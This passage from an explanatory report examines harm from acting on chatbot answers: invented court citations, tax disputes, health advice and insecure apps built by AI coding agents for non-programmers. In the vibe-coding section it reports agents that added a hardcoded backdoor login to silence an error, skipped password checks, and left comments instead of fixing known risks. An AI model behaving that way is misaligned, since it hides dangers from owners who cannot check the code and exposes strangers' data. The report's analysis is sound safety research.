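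Searching for the case name would not catch every error. Of the 29 entries, 22 involved at least one invented source. The other seven involved false quotations or misrepresented sources, which someone would have to read and understand the source to notice. Some people also check badly. In *Smith v. Santander Consumer USA*, the plaintiff got permission to file a "Case Law Verification Index", and the index contained more invented material.

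The 587 entries involving lawyers show that people with legal training don't always check either. Lawyers know how to look up a case and have a professional duty to, so lack of knowledge can't be the main reason for those errors. They may skip the check for the same reasons other people do, such as being short of time or getting an answer that looks right.

### Tax and money

Cases that trace a particular financial loss to a particular chatbot answer are hard to find. The two documented British tax cases involve invented or irrelevant arguments, but both were disputes over money the tax authority was already demanding.

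Felicity Harber owed £16,326 in capital gains tax and was appealing a £3,265 penalty for failing to report it. She gave the tribunal summaries of nine earlier decisions that supported her excuses, but all nine were fabricated. She said the cases came from "a friend in a solicitor's office". She lost the appeal, although the Law Gazette reports that the judge accepted she didn't know the cases were fake. The law firm Kingsley Napley notes that she had not taken professional advice on the tax because it would have been "expensive".

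Bodrul Zzaman used AI-generated arguments to contest a £2,501 charge connected with child benefit, and the tribunal found them unclear or irrelevant, according to The Tax Faculty's *When AI Gets It Wrong*. The charge was for the 2018–19 tax year, before ChatGPT existed, so a chatbot can't have caused it. Relying on AI may have kept him from making a better argument, but nobody knows whether a better one was available.

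A chatbot error that caused a tax bill could be hard to trace. Someone might ask whether they need to report the sale of a flat, get a wrong answer and report nothing. They would see no sign of a problem until the tax authority wrote to them, perhaps years later. By then they might have deleted the conversation or forgotten that they used a chatbot. This may be one reason such cases are missing from the record, even though Saturn's test found that chatbots often leave out required figures and deadlines.

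The source of tax advice can also affect the penalty for an error. According to the tax law firm Wood LLP, relying on a professional is a well-established way for US taxpayers to show they acted reasonably, and the tax authority may waive a penalty even if the adviser was wrong. Someone who relied only on a chatbot can't count on the same treatment.

### Why the same error does more damage in some fields

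The fields differ in how visible an error is, whether the user can reverse it, who suffers from it and whether anyone else checks.

| | Home treatment | Court filing | Tax and investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the error show before it does damage? | Often not, since the first sign may be illness | Often, if someone looks up the citation | Seldom; a tax demand may come years later |
| Can the user undo it? | Sometimes, but not a death or lasting injury | Often, by correcting the filing before the court rules | A tax return, usually; an investment loss, often not |
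| Who bears the harm? | The user and their family | The user, the other side and the court | Mostly the user |
| Who checks after the user acts? | Nobody, unless the user seeks care | The other side and the judge | The tax authority checks some returns; nobody checks an investment |

How early an error is found depends largely on whether someone else has the reason and skill to look for it. An invented citation in a court filing is found early because the opposing side has both, but nobody has a similar reason to check what a stranger puts on their food.

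A later check reduces the harm in proportion to the errors it catches. The formula for expected harm at the start of this report covers only what users miss, so it needs another factor for the share that later readers also miss. If opponents and judges caught nine in ten invented citations (a hypothetical figure), only a tenth would influence a decision. For a home remedy the factor is 1, because there is no later reader. Even a caught citation does harm, because the other side has paid a lawyer to find it and the judge has spent time on it. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that this extra work falls on U.S. federal courts already short of judges and backlogged, so people in unrelated lawsuits may wait longer.

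The amount of checking also varies widely within each field. Someone who wants to start a prescription drug normally has to get past a doctor and a pharmacist, but anyone can stop taking one without permission, as in Wan's case. The man with bromism bypassed both professionals by buying a chemical online. In law, the judge sees only what people file. A tenant who does not contest an eviction because of a chatbot's incorrect answer that there is no defense will never appear in Charlotin's database, though the harm could be much greater than a $100 penalty.

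Generated software is a further case, because a program can appear to work while it exposes other people's data.

### How often harm occurs

Nobody knows how often people come to harm by acting on a chatbot's answer. A rate requires two numbers:

rate of harm = people harmed ÷ people who acted on an answer

Case reports and lawsuits provide a few examples of harm, but they can't establish how often it happens because they don't count everyone who used a model. More than 40 million people a day turn to ChatGPT for health information, according to an OpenAI analysis cited in ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*. That is about 14.6 billion person-days of use a year. If one person-day in a million led to a serious injury, there would be 14,600 injuries a year, while a rate of one in a billion would mean about 15. The handful of published cases is compatible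 with either figure, since most injured people don't sue and most doctors don't publish reports about their patients.

Even a complete count of injured users would not show how much harm chatbots cause. So many people ask them about their health that some will fall seriously ill soon afterward, whatever the chatbot tells them. Researchers would need to compare how often harm came to users and to similar people who looked for help elsewhere.

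Charlotin's database has the same limitation, since, as Vaquill points out, nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged. The database's total has roughly tripled since Bloomberg Government reported an estimated 712 decisions, about 90% of them written in 2025. The rise could come from more people using chatbots or from judges and opponents learning to look for invented cases, and the figures can't distinguish between these causes.

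A survey by Uswitch, a British price comparison service, found that 23% of AI users said wrong advice from a chatbot had caused them a real problem, as reported in Advanced Television's *Research* (2026). The problems included embarrassment (30%), financial losses (25%) and health scares (24%). If these are percentages of the people who had a problem, about 6% of AI users lost money. A health scare may involve no injury, and the reported results don't include how much money people lost.

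In a 2025 survey for Pearl.com, a professional services platform, a higher share of U.S. adults (19% of 2,000) said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice, according to PBS News' *When managing your money, take a chatbot's 'confidence'* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the Verasight survey from the following year, in which the shares of adults who had made a spending or investment decision based on AI add up to only 14%, since people can't lose money by following advice they didn't follow. The samples or the questions may have differed, or some of Pearl.com's respondents may have answered imprecisely.

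Both surveys are weak evidence. Nobody checked whether the advice was wrong or whether it caused the loss, and an investor who loses money in a falling market may blame a chatbot whose advice was sound. The surveys also miss harm to people who never discovered the mistake or who died. Both companies also have a commercial interest in people looking for help beyond a chatbot. Uswitch's finding that 18% of UK adults had acted on a chatbot's personal advice without a second opinion may be more useful, since people know whether they asked someone else.

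### What ECRI's ranking means

ECRI, an independent nonprofit that works on patient safety, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first among its top ten health technology hazards for 2026. Sudden loss of access to computer systems and patient records came second. ECRI says it chooses topics through a review that draws on incident investigations, reporting databases and its own tests of medical devices, but it has not published a score or a count of injuries that would explain why chatbots came first.

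The ranking is therefore an expert judgment about what deserves attention, and it doesn't show that chatbots injure more patients than the other nine hazards. For chatbots, ECRI's *Examining the Greatest Health Technology Threats of 2026* refers to tests in which models recommended products or methods that could lead to harm, whereas it states that patients have died from tubing misconnections, which it ranks fifth. A new hazard that is spreading quickly may reasonably rank above an older one with more known victims, because there is still time to prevent most of the harm.

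ECRI's term "misuse" covers doctors, nurses and hospital purchasing staff as well as untrained users. In its main example, a chatbot wrongly approved placing a return electrode, part of the equipment for electrical surgery, over a patient's shoulder blade, where it could cause burns. A member of the public would have no reason to ask about that. The ranking supports the view that fluent wrong answers are a serious safety problem in medicine, but it is little help in estimating how often people come to harm at home.

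### Compared with what?

Many people who ask a chatbot could not have asked a professional instead. Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, writes about the self-represented people in Charlotin's database. She says most Americans cannot afford a lawyer, so it is no wonder that people depend on free or cheap AI tools, and she calls it a scandal that the tools have let so many of them down. ECRI expects rising costs and hospital closures to push more patients toward chatbots. In the Uswitch survey, people willing to take a chatbot's advice over a professional's gave speed (43%) and price (41%) as reasons, and 21% of all respondents said they would feel embarrassed or judged if they asked a professional.

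For these users, a comparison with a good doctor or lawyer sets the wrong standard. The relevant measure is

benefit of the chatbot = outcome with the chatbot − outcome with what the person would otherwise have done

A chatbot that is wrong a third of the time could still help someone whose only alternative is a friend who is wrong half the time. Incident reports don't show this benefit, because a person who goes to the hospital on a chatbot's recommendation and recovers has no reason to sue and is unlikely to appear in a medical journal. The published record is therefore bound to make chatbots look worse than they are, though nobody can tell by how much.

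In the Oxford trial, the best direct comparison so far, people using 2024 models did no better than people using their usual sources. But the control group could look things up, so the trial didn't compare chatbots with no help at all, which is the comparison that matters for people who can't search well or don't understand what they find.

Other evidence of benefit is indirect. The chatbots in the bladder cancer and MIT Sloan tests gave largely sound advice, but neither test measured whether anyone became healthier or better off. In JUSTICE's survey, chatbot users contacted legal helplines and Citizens Advice somewhat more often than other people with disputes. Some may have done so because a chatbot suggested it, or people who look for help in one place may also look in others. Uswitch found that 21% of users now open up more to friends and family and 16% open up less, but the difference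 is small and the survey has the weaknesses already described.

The argument from lack of access also depends on what happens if the person does nothing. Without a chatbot, the man with bromism would probably have kept eating ordinary salt, and Wan might have kept taking her medicine as prescribed. Doing nothing was safer for both, and both could see a doctor. Winters had seen several doctors over the years but felt they had dismissed his symptoms. Expense doesn't seem to have been his main obstacle, so cheaper appointments alone might not have changed his behavior.

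Someone who does nothing before a court deadline can lose the case, so a chatbot that explains what a court order requires and when the reply is due may help a self-represented plaintiff a good deal. Invented citations do not help the plaintiff and can lead to a sanction. A brief with no citations might have been weak, but it would not have led to that sanction.

People without access to a professional have the most to gain from a correct answer, but a wrong one can also harm them most because they have fewer ways to catch it. A patient who sees a doctor regularly may mention a new supplement at the next appointment, while a patient without a doctor may take it until they become ill. An average across all users would hide both effects, so a fair trial would recruit people who cannot afford an expert and compare those given a chatbot with those who rely on whatever they have now.

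## Software made by people who cannot read the code

Unlike a chatbot's advice, a program can take effect without a person acting on it. People who never learned to program can now describe an application in ordinary language and have an AI agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps, write the code, connect a database and publish the result. If something looks wrong, they say so and the agent revises the code. Programmers call this vibe coding, and Sarkar and Drosos, in *Vibe coding* (2025), date its real beginning to February 2025. Deng, Fan and Meng, in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026), write that Lovable, a popular service, reported over 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026. They also collected 9,041 open-source applications written almost entirely by AI. The median application had 8,254 lines of code and about eight days between its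 first and last saved changes.

A published application keeps running without any further decision from its owner, whereas the man with bromism had to buy the chemical and keep eating it, and could have stopped on any day. The application responds to requests, including those from strangers, until someone takes it down. The people whose records it holds may never have used a generative model, so they were given no answer they could doubt or check. In the formula for expected harm, publishing the application is the action, and severity grows with the number of people whose records are in the database.

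### Why trying the program does not reveal the fault

*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) distinguishes functional correctness (the program gives the intended results) from security correctness (the program protects data even when someone attacks it). People who try out their own application test only its functional correctness.

Suppose a physiotherapist asks for an app in which patients log in and see their own treatment notes. The physiotherapist creates two test patients and logs in as each. Both times the app shows the right patient's notes, so it seems finished.

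When Anna logs in, the app's page runs in her browser and requests her notes from the database. The page contains a key that the database requires before it replies. Every visitor's browser receives the same key, so the key identifies the app but not the person making the request. Anyone can find the key with a browser's built-in tools and then request all the notes from the database.

The database needs its own rule to return a record only if the person requesting it has logged in and the record belongs to them. Programmers call this row-level security because each record is a row in a database table. The accompanying table shows what the database returns with and without the rule.

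| Request | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's page asks for Anna's notes | Anna's notes | Anna's notes |
| Anna asks for everyone's notes | Everyone's notes | Anna's notes |
| A stranger who hasn't logged in asks for everyone's notes | Everyone's notes | Nothing |

The physiotherapist's test covers only the first row, where the rule makes no difference.

Palmer (2025), in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, reports that applications built with Lovable often lacked secure database rules, so attackers could get around the limits on the screen. Superblocks' *Lovable Vulnerability Explained* (2025) adds that in many cases the public key was enough to copy entire tables of users or payments. Superblocks sells a competing tool, but the official U.S. record, NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, also describes strangers reading and writing data without logging in. Lovable disputes that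 record, arguing that customers accept responsibility for protecting their applications' data.

Deng and colleagues found other faults that ordinary use would not reveal. The sign-in code of one published application looked up the email address and let the person in without checking the password. A comment in the code said to add the check later, but the agent never did. An owner who typed the right password would not have noticed the problem, because only a wrong password would have exposed it. In another application, the agent responded to a log-in error by adding a second way in, with a fixed username and password written into the code, and the owner would have seen only that the error was gone.

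### Tests of models without users

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, the most demanding recent test, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) took 150 known security flaws, removed the code around each one, and asked six AI agents to write it again from a description that didn't mention security. They made three tasks of different sizes from each flaw, 450 in all. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked and whether a real attack succeeded against it.

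Depending on the agent, 73.6% to 91.3% of the programs worked. Claude Fable 5 passed both tests most often, producing code that worked and resisted the attack in 25.1% of tasks. The agents did relatively well where security is part of careful programming, such as checking that data fits the space reserved for it, and worst where it depends on an unstated policy. Only 18.3% of attempts at access-control tasks passed both tests, and fewer than 1% did when the task was to keep a reply from revealing information it should not.

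Every task came from a place where an earlier version of the software had a flaw, and the researchers favored difficult cases, so these figures do not mean that three-quarters of all generated code is insecure. Some agents also reproduced the original flawed code from memory, which they could not do with a new application. Several of the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes one of the six models, although that model ranked in the middle.

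Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, compared models from different years on the same 119 short programming tasks, with 100 attempts at each, and measured how often a program worked but failed a security test. The table gives approximate rates for OpenAI's and Google's main models, calculated from the latest rate and the published changes.

| Developer | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
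|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 30% (GPT-4o) | 10% (GPT-5) | 13% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Google | 31% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 24% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 28% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

Most of OpenAI's improvement had therefore happened by 2025. The researchers tested each later model only against the first, so the small rises since then may be due to chance. Google's figures understate its progress, because Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs worked more often than Gemini 1.5 Pro's (94% against 69%). Among programs that worked, the insecure share fell from roughly 44% to 30%. In all five Chinese model families in the study, which anyone can download, the latest version did better than the one before. But some new models brought back flaws that their predecessors had avoided, so an upgrade can make a particular kind of program less safe.

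### What auditors found in published applications

Deng and colleagues examined 200 applications chosen at random from 984 open-source, AI-written applications that were live on the web. AI auditors searched the code, another agent tried harmless attacks on the live sites, and two researchers had to agree that each flaw was exploitable. The team confirmed 1,186 flaws and rated about two-thirds of them high or critical in severity. Of the 200 applications, 182 had at least one flaw, and 64% had an access control flaw, the category that includes the missing rule in the physiotherapist's app.

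Other auditors searched more applications for exposed data. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that Red Access, an Israeli security firm, looked for publicly reachable apps and files made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) reports that the Hamburg firm Crissy Field, working with the newspaper Handelsblatt, examined Lovable projects from December 2025 to September 2026 that stored their data in Supabase, the database service Lovable connects to most often. TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware ridden apps* gives the number of Lovable applications with critical flaws in 2025.

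| Source | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TechRadar | 1,645 Lovable applications | 170 (10%) had critical flaws |
| Axios | 380,000 public apps and files | About 5,000 (1.3%) held sensitive company data |
| Deng and colleagues | 200 live applications | 182 (91%) had at least one exploitable flaw |
| KIberblick | 34,545 Lovable projects using Supabase | 24,664 (71%) sent records without a login; 7,403 (21%) sent records with email addresses |

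The 71% includes records meant to be public, such as a restaurant's menu. The 21% is closer to a rate of real exposure, though owners may have meant to publish some of those addresses as contact details. The 91% counts every exploitable flaw, including minor ones. None of these audits included a matched group of applications written by people, so they can't show how much of the problem is due to AI.

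The audits also don't show who made the applications. Deng and colleagues selected them by the share of code that AI had written, which can also be high when a skilled programmer uses an agent. The causes of the flaws may be more relevant to non-programmers. The researchers attributed 658 of the 1,186 flaws (55.5%) to a security requirement that the application needed but the request did not state, and only nine to an unsafe instruction. The count of nine is probably low, because the researchers could see an unsafe instruction only if someone had saved it with the code. Still, most owners had apparently left out something that a programmer might have known to ask for, rather than asked for something dangerous.

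### Two exposed databases

Moltbook was a social network on which AI agents posted, commented and voted. *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷* (wiwi, 2026) recounts that its founder said AI had produced the whole product and that he had not written a line of code. The site worked and agents used it, but the security firm Wiz discovered that a wrongly configured database let anyone read and change everything in it. The exposed data included 35,000 email addresses, private messages between agents, and 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords for software. A stranger could have posted as any agent on the site or rewritten what others had posted. A correct database rule would have prevented this, and so would testing whether someone could get the data without logging in.

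The second case is an education application, generated from a typed description, that Lovable had showcased. According to TechRadar, the researcher Taimur Khan found 16 flaws in it, six of them critical. The application exposed more than 18,000 user records, including those of teachers and students. Anyone could view the data, delete accounts, change credit balances or send bulk emails.

In both cases, researchers showed what an attacker could have done. This is strong evidence that the data was exposed, but it does not show whether anyone had already misused it. Copying a database leaves it unchanged, so the owner may never find out that it was copied.

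### Studies of the people who build

There is much less research on non-programmers than on models. Sarkar and Drosos analyzed videos of people vibe coding and concluded that programming expertise was essential for doing it well, but none of the videos featured a non-programmer. Later studies have mostly observed people with some programming experience, whose results are at best a rough guide to how complete beginners would do.

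In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), 14 developers worked with AI coding assistants. Most said they didn't fully trust AI with security, yet none mentioned security in their first request and only two noticed a security problem without prompting. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) compared people who wrote code with and without AI on two security tasks. Nobody in either group produced a fully secure solution, although participants knew that security would count. Most were still confident in their code. On one task, three people without AI and one with it recognized that their solution was insecure. On the other, five people without AI and two with it did.

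In a third experiment, *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) found that, among participants using Google's Gemini, those without security experience wrote more secure code on average than those with it. Without AI, the two groups scored almost the same. Gemini may supply some of the security knowledge that people lack. But these participants could program, and those who worked without AI averaged nearly seven years of experience.

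*SWE-chat* (2026) analyzed real coding sessions with an automatic scanner. The scanner found 0.47 possible flaws per 1,000 lines when the AI wrote the code, 0.15 when people and the AI wrote it together, and 0.12 when people wrote it alone. People may choose different methods for different jobs, so the comparison doesn't prove that having the AI write the code caused the higher rate. The low rate for joint work suggests that people who help write the code catch or prevent some flaws, which users who can't read it are unable to do.

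### Safe settings and the wording of the request

A safe default protects people who never open the settings page. The advisory *CVE 2025 48757* (2025) traces the Lovable flaw to the failure to enforce secure default rules. Axios reports that some vibe-coding tools made applications public unless the user changed a setting. Dor Zvi, the head of Red Access, says of his mother, who uses Lovable, "I don't think she will think about role-based access" (eWeek, *Thousands of AI ‘Vibe Coding’ Apps May Expose Sensitive Medical, Business Data*).

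In November 2026, the security firm Claroc reported 35,578 applications made with the Build mode of the chatbot Grok that anyone could open without signing in. Many were harmless, but one contained an intensive care patient's clinical briefing, according to *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* (Popular AI, 2026). The applications then went offline, according to *Elon Musk's Grok Exposed 3,784 Medical Exams and Navy Contractor Data* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

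Good default settings don't fully protect an app, because owners can override them. Pluto Security's *CVE-2025–48757* says that Lovable and similar services have improved their settings since 2025, but that incorrect access rules remain the most common flaw in Pluto's scans, often because someone has changed the default. Pluto has security services to sell, but Crissy Field's 2026 results also suggest that the problem persists. An owner whose app shows an empty page after the database refuses a request may ask the agent to "make it work", and the quickest fix is to give everyone access.

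Deng and colleagues tested whether different requests would have prevented known flaws. They chose 70 flaws from their audit, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent for the same feature again, three times under each condition.

| Condition | Flaw came back |
|---|---|
| Short request from a non-expert | 25.7% |
| The same, plus "review your changes" | 23.8% |
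| The same, plus "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Short request, with security instructions built into the agent | 11.9% |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 45.7% |

The detailed request did worst, apparently because the agent followed its instructions literally and used less judgment. Beginners therefore do no worse by writing simple requests, and they do better when they ask for production-ready software. Wu and colleagues also found that adding one sentence asking for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 24.7% to 46.2%, but raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by only about one percentage point. Even with that sentence, more than half of Sol's programs failed at least one of the two tests. A company could add such a sentence to every request, which would also help protect users who don't know to write it.

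### Scans, backups and confirmation

A scan before publication can find a missing access rule, but it also needs to test the rules that exist. Lovable added a security scan after the 2025 disclosure, but critics faulted it for not confirming that the access rules worked, according to Plushcap's *Lovable Vulnerability Explained*, a summary of the Superblocks article. A scan that checks only whether a rule exists would pass the physiotherapist's app with a rule that lets everyone see every record. A better scan would log in as Anna and try to fetch Ben's notes. App store review does not replace this test. Apple checks for malware and compliance with its own rules but apparently not the developer's database, according to heise online's *Millionfold data leaks at AI apps*.

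Whether non-programmers can act on a scan's results remains largely untested. The evidence from agents is discouraging for designs that rely on the owner to respond. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, the flaw came back in 434 runs. In 90 of those the agent had recognized the risk, but it often left a warning or a comment instead of making the needed repair. An owner who can't read code can do little with "row-level security disabled on table notes", and may reasonably assume that a working app is safe to publish. Deng and colleagues recommend blocking completion until the agent has dealt with the risk. Where only the owner can decide, the scan could show a question that takes no training to answer, such as "Should strangers be able to read your patients' notes?"

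Other protections limit damage from an agent that changes or deletes data. If the application has separate test and live copies, the agent can work on the test copy, which holds invented records, so a mistaken command destroys nothing of value. A backup lets the owner restore the live data without understanding what went wrong, as long as the agent can't delete the backup too. Requiring confirmation before an irreversible action depends more on the user. Someone who can't read a database command will probably approve it, but they could recognize a mistake if the message said "This will permanently delete 1,200 patient records." The audits of published applications looked for security flaws, so they don't show how well any of these measures work.

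Backups also don't help people whose data has already leaked, and they can cause leaks. In one project Deng and colleagues examined, the application saved copies of its database as files, and the agent left it to the owner to keep them out of the public code repository. The owner uploaded them with everything else, exposing users' names, email addresses and scrambled passwords.

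## Limits built into the product

*Hierarchy of Controls*, from the U.S. public health agency CDC, ranks five kinds of workplace protection from generally most to least effective: eliminating the hazard, substituting something safer, engineering controls, administrative controls and protective equipment. The version for machinery, which *Understanding the Hierarchy of Controls* (2011) traces to the international standard ISO 12100, also begins with safe design, followed by guards, then warnings and training. The table applies this order to a power saw and a chatbot.

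| Step | Power saw | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard by design | Sell the wood already cut | Don't write schedules for stopping prescription drugs |
| Guard against it | A switch stops the blade when the cover opens | Give no dose until the user has entered the child's weight |
| Warn and train | A label and a manual | A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes |

The order suits misuse without malice because the early measures work even if the user is tired, trusting or ignorant of the subject. In the formula for expected harm, a design change can lower the chance that the answer is wrong, whereas a warning can lower only the share of errors that users miss or act on, and only if they read it, doubt the right sentence and know how to check it. Well-meaning people sometimes get around guards that slow them down, as some owners of vibe-coded apps did when they loosened secure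 settings. The order is a rule of thumb, so each limit needs its own evidence.

### Declining or narrowing advice

The simplest way to remove a hazard is for the chatbot not to answer. A company can train the model to decline certain requests, or limit what it says in response. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) separates three things a health chatbot might offer. Educational information is general knowledge that is safe for anyone, clinical judgment is advice about a particular person that needs professional oversight, and definitive diagnosis belongs to licensed clinicians.

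In Bowen Wan's case, a chatbot limited to educational information could have explained what the drug does and why reducing the dose can cause seizures, but it would not have written the schedule that her parents allege ChatGPT designed.

This limit works only if the system identifies a request as one it should decline. A user who asks how people usually reduce their dose of a drug, without mentioning that they take it, might get much the same schedule as "general information". The man with bromism may have read a true statement about chemistry, and a rule against personal medical advice would not have stopped him from applying it to his food. Narrowing what the system answers withholds good advice along with bad. There is little evidence of what more refusals would do, because chatbots have rarely declined to answer in tests (twice in 250 health questions in the Los Angeles audit).

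### Restricting answers to vetted documents

A company can instead have the system search only an approved collection, such as a health service's own pages, and have the model write its answer from the passages the search returns. The model then has less need to guess at facts that were rare in its training text.

The evidence for this limit is mostly indirect. In the test based on BBC reports, most errors came from failing to find the right page, and few from misreading it. A good collection should therefore prevent many errors, if the chatbot declines to answer when nothing in the collection fits. If it answers from its training instead, the user may not notice. Somebody also has to keep the documents accurate, since the models in the Mount Sinai study sometimes repeated a false recommendation that researchers had planted in a hospital letter.

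Vetted documents contain nothing about the user. OpenAI has tried to provide that information by letting people connect their medical records and fitness data to ChatGPT, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. A chatbot with access to a connected record could have learned that the vomiting patient in the earlier test had diabetes, but not that the patient had missed an insulin injection. Users who connect their records also give up some privacy. In a Pew survey cited by Tanatarova (2026) in *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*, 51% of Americans worried about the privacy and security of their data when health care uses AI.

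### Asking before advising

Chatbots seldom ask for missing facts on their own, so a company that wants them to do so has to build the questions in. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's test of this on people with real symptoms. The research chatbot, which used Gemini 2.0 Flash, ran in the Fitbit app in the United States from June 2025 to April 2026. Participants described their symptoms and received a list of possible diagnoses. Of the 40,000 Fitbit users who enrolled, 13,917 completed at least one conversation. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions of the chatbot.

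| Version | How it ran the conversation |
|---|---|
| User-led | Replied to whatever the user chose to write, like an ordinary chatbot |
| Fixed questions | Asked everyone the same standard medical questions, in no more than six turns |
| Flexible questions | Covered the same ground but could skip what was irrelevant |
| Dynamic, live list | Chose its own questions and gave an updated list at every turn |
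| Dynamic, final list | Chose its own questions and gave a list only at the end |

The standard questions are ones doctors learn to ask, such as where the symptom is, when it began, how severe it is and what makes it better or worse. The dynamic approach came from an earlier Google project. *Towards better health conversations* (Schaekermann and Sayres, 2025) describes it as a "wayfinding" agent that guides users instead of waiting for them to ask the right question.

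The researchers asked participants what diagnosis a health professional had given them, and asked again two weeks later if necessary. They obtained 1,228 usable answers, and three family doctors reviewed 517 of these cases. For each case, two doctors read the conversation with the chatbot's suggestions removed, and each listed five possible diagnoses. The third doctor ranked their lists and the chatbot's without knowing who had written them, then learned the reported diagnosis and looked for it in each list. A list counted as accurate if the diagnosis was among its five entries.

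Accuracy was 75.6% for the two versions with standard questions and 71.4% for the two dynamic versions, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.155). All four outperformed the user-led version, on average by what Breda and colleagues call "27.34% higher accuracy". This could mean 27.34 percentage points, or it could mean that accuracy was 27.34% higher in relative terms. Taking 73.5% as the average for the four versions, the two readings give these results for the user-led version:

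percentage points: 73.5% − 27.3 points = 46.2%

relative increase: 73.5% ÷ 1.2734 = 57.7%

The first reading is more likely. Breda and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001, so a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times if the questions made no difference. If the comparison used the 517 reviewed cases and each version had about a fifth of them, a gap of 27 points would easily meet that standard. The relative reading implies a gap of about 16 points, which would give a p-value of around 0.002. This isn't conclusive, because the calculation depends on both assumptions. But even on the smaller reading, about 16 more people in every 100 got a list that included their diagnosis.

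Some of the gap may have other causes. One passage in the paper says the user-led version was restricted only to health topics, while another adds that it had to list diagnoses. If some of its conversations ended with fewer than five suggestions, it had fewer chances to match. The 1,228 are fewer than one in ten of the people who completed a conversation, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups were alike. People who lost patience with the questions may have dropped out, leaving more thorough people in the count. Participants could also report a diagnosis they already had, and questions about their medical history may have prompted them to mention it.

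The information in the conversation seems to have mattered more than the model's strength. When the researchers gave the finished conversations to newer Gemini models, the lists improved only slightly. That comparison can't show whether a newer model would have asked better questions.

Asking questions also fails if the user doesn't answer them. One participant, whose reported diagnosis was Hashimoto's disease, a thyroid disorder, opened with "Fatigue". The chatbot asked several questions at once, about how long the fatigue had lasted, how severe it was and what other symptoms there were. The participant answered only "Headache". The reviewing doctor judged that the conversation never produced enough information to support the diagnosis. Asking one short question at a time might work better with someone like this, but it makes the conversation longer.

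SymptomAI's lists also did well against the doctors' lists. The third doctor ranked the chatbot's list first in 53% of cases, compared with 33% expected by chance, and the odds that it contained the reported diagnosis were about 2.5 times as high. But the doctors worked from someone else's interview. In *SymptomAI*, a summary on Google's research site, Breda and Sunshine (2026) acknowledge that doctors might have asked different questions and would normally also see the patient. The paper's results and methods sections also differ on whether the third doctor still didn't know which list was the chatbot's when checking for the diagnosis.

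The SymptomAI study scored the chatbot's list of possible diagnoses but did not record what users did after reading it. In the Oxford trial, chatbots mentioned a relevant condition about twice as often as users named one in their final answers. SymptomAI similarly left users to choose among the conditions it listed. Across all 1,228 cases, an automated rater found the reported diagnosis in the top five 73% of the time, but in first place only 43% of the time. The SymptomAI study also did not score whether the advice about urgency was right, which matters more for safety than the name of the condition.

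Participants reported their own diagnoses and may have misremembered them, and some of the health professionals who made the diagnoses may have been wrong. Such errors probably affected all five versions, so they make the exact percentages more doubtful than the advantage of asking questions. Fitbit users are not typical of the public, and 77% of those who reported a diagnosis were women. The researchers found similar accuracy for 1,509 people from a general survey panel, but those people filled in a questionnaire, so their results don't show how they would have responded to a chatbot's questions.

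### Sending urgent cases to a person

A chatbot can tell users to seek care or connect them to someone who provides it. Connecting them leaves less to the user but requires a staffed service. Vatanparvar and colleagues, who work at Amazon, tested ten models that could book appointments, renew prescriptions and start video visits for simulated patients in 1,200 scenarios. They illustrate the risk with two imaginary agents given the same appointment request. One books the appointment correctly without asking how severe the symptoms are. The other asks, finds a possible drug interaction and arranges an urgent video visit.

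The models' pass rates for this kind of triage ranged from 32% to 88%, and a common failure was to carry out an administrative request without screening the patient. The strongest models failed on clinical safety in only 1% to 3% of cases, but in some of those cases they left out crisis contacts in an emergency. A panel of language models scored the conversations, and clinicians who rated a sample usually came within one point of the panel on a five-point scale. However, the patients were simulated, and the Oxford trial showed how poorly simulated patients can predict what real people do.

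Ashley Alexander, OpenAI's vice president of health products, told reporters in July 2026 that the company's latest models recommend emergency care more than 99% of the time when they should, and avoid recommending it needlessly 99% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare. These figures come from OpenAI's own evaluations. In *AcuityBench*, GPT-5.4 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 18% of conversations. Both results can be true, because *AcuityBench* covered every level of urgency and tested an earlier model. A single referral figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which cases it covers.

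### Withholding doubtful answers

A product can also withhold an answer when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. The threshold should rise with the harm a wrong answer would do, as in the scoring rule Kalai and colleagues proposed. Users then don't have to judge low-confidence answers, because the product doesn't show them.

The benefit depends on how well the system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, a right answer received more confidence than a wrong one about 75% of the time. The table uses invented numbers based on roughly that rate.

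| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Withheld | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Shown | 760 | 40 | 800 |

The error rate among the answers shown falls from 10% to 5%, but for every 60 wrong answers the product withholds, users lose 140 right ones. Withholding answers is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than 140/60, or about 2.3, times as much harm as a right one does good. That is probably true of drug doses and probably not of recipe ideas, so a single threshold would be too strict for some questions and too lax for others.

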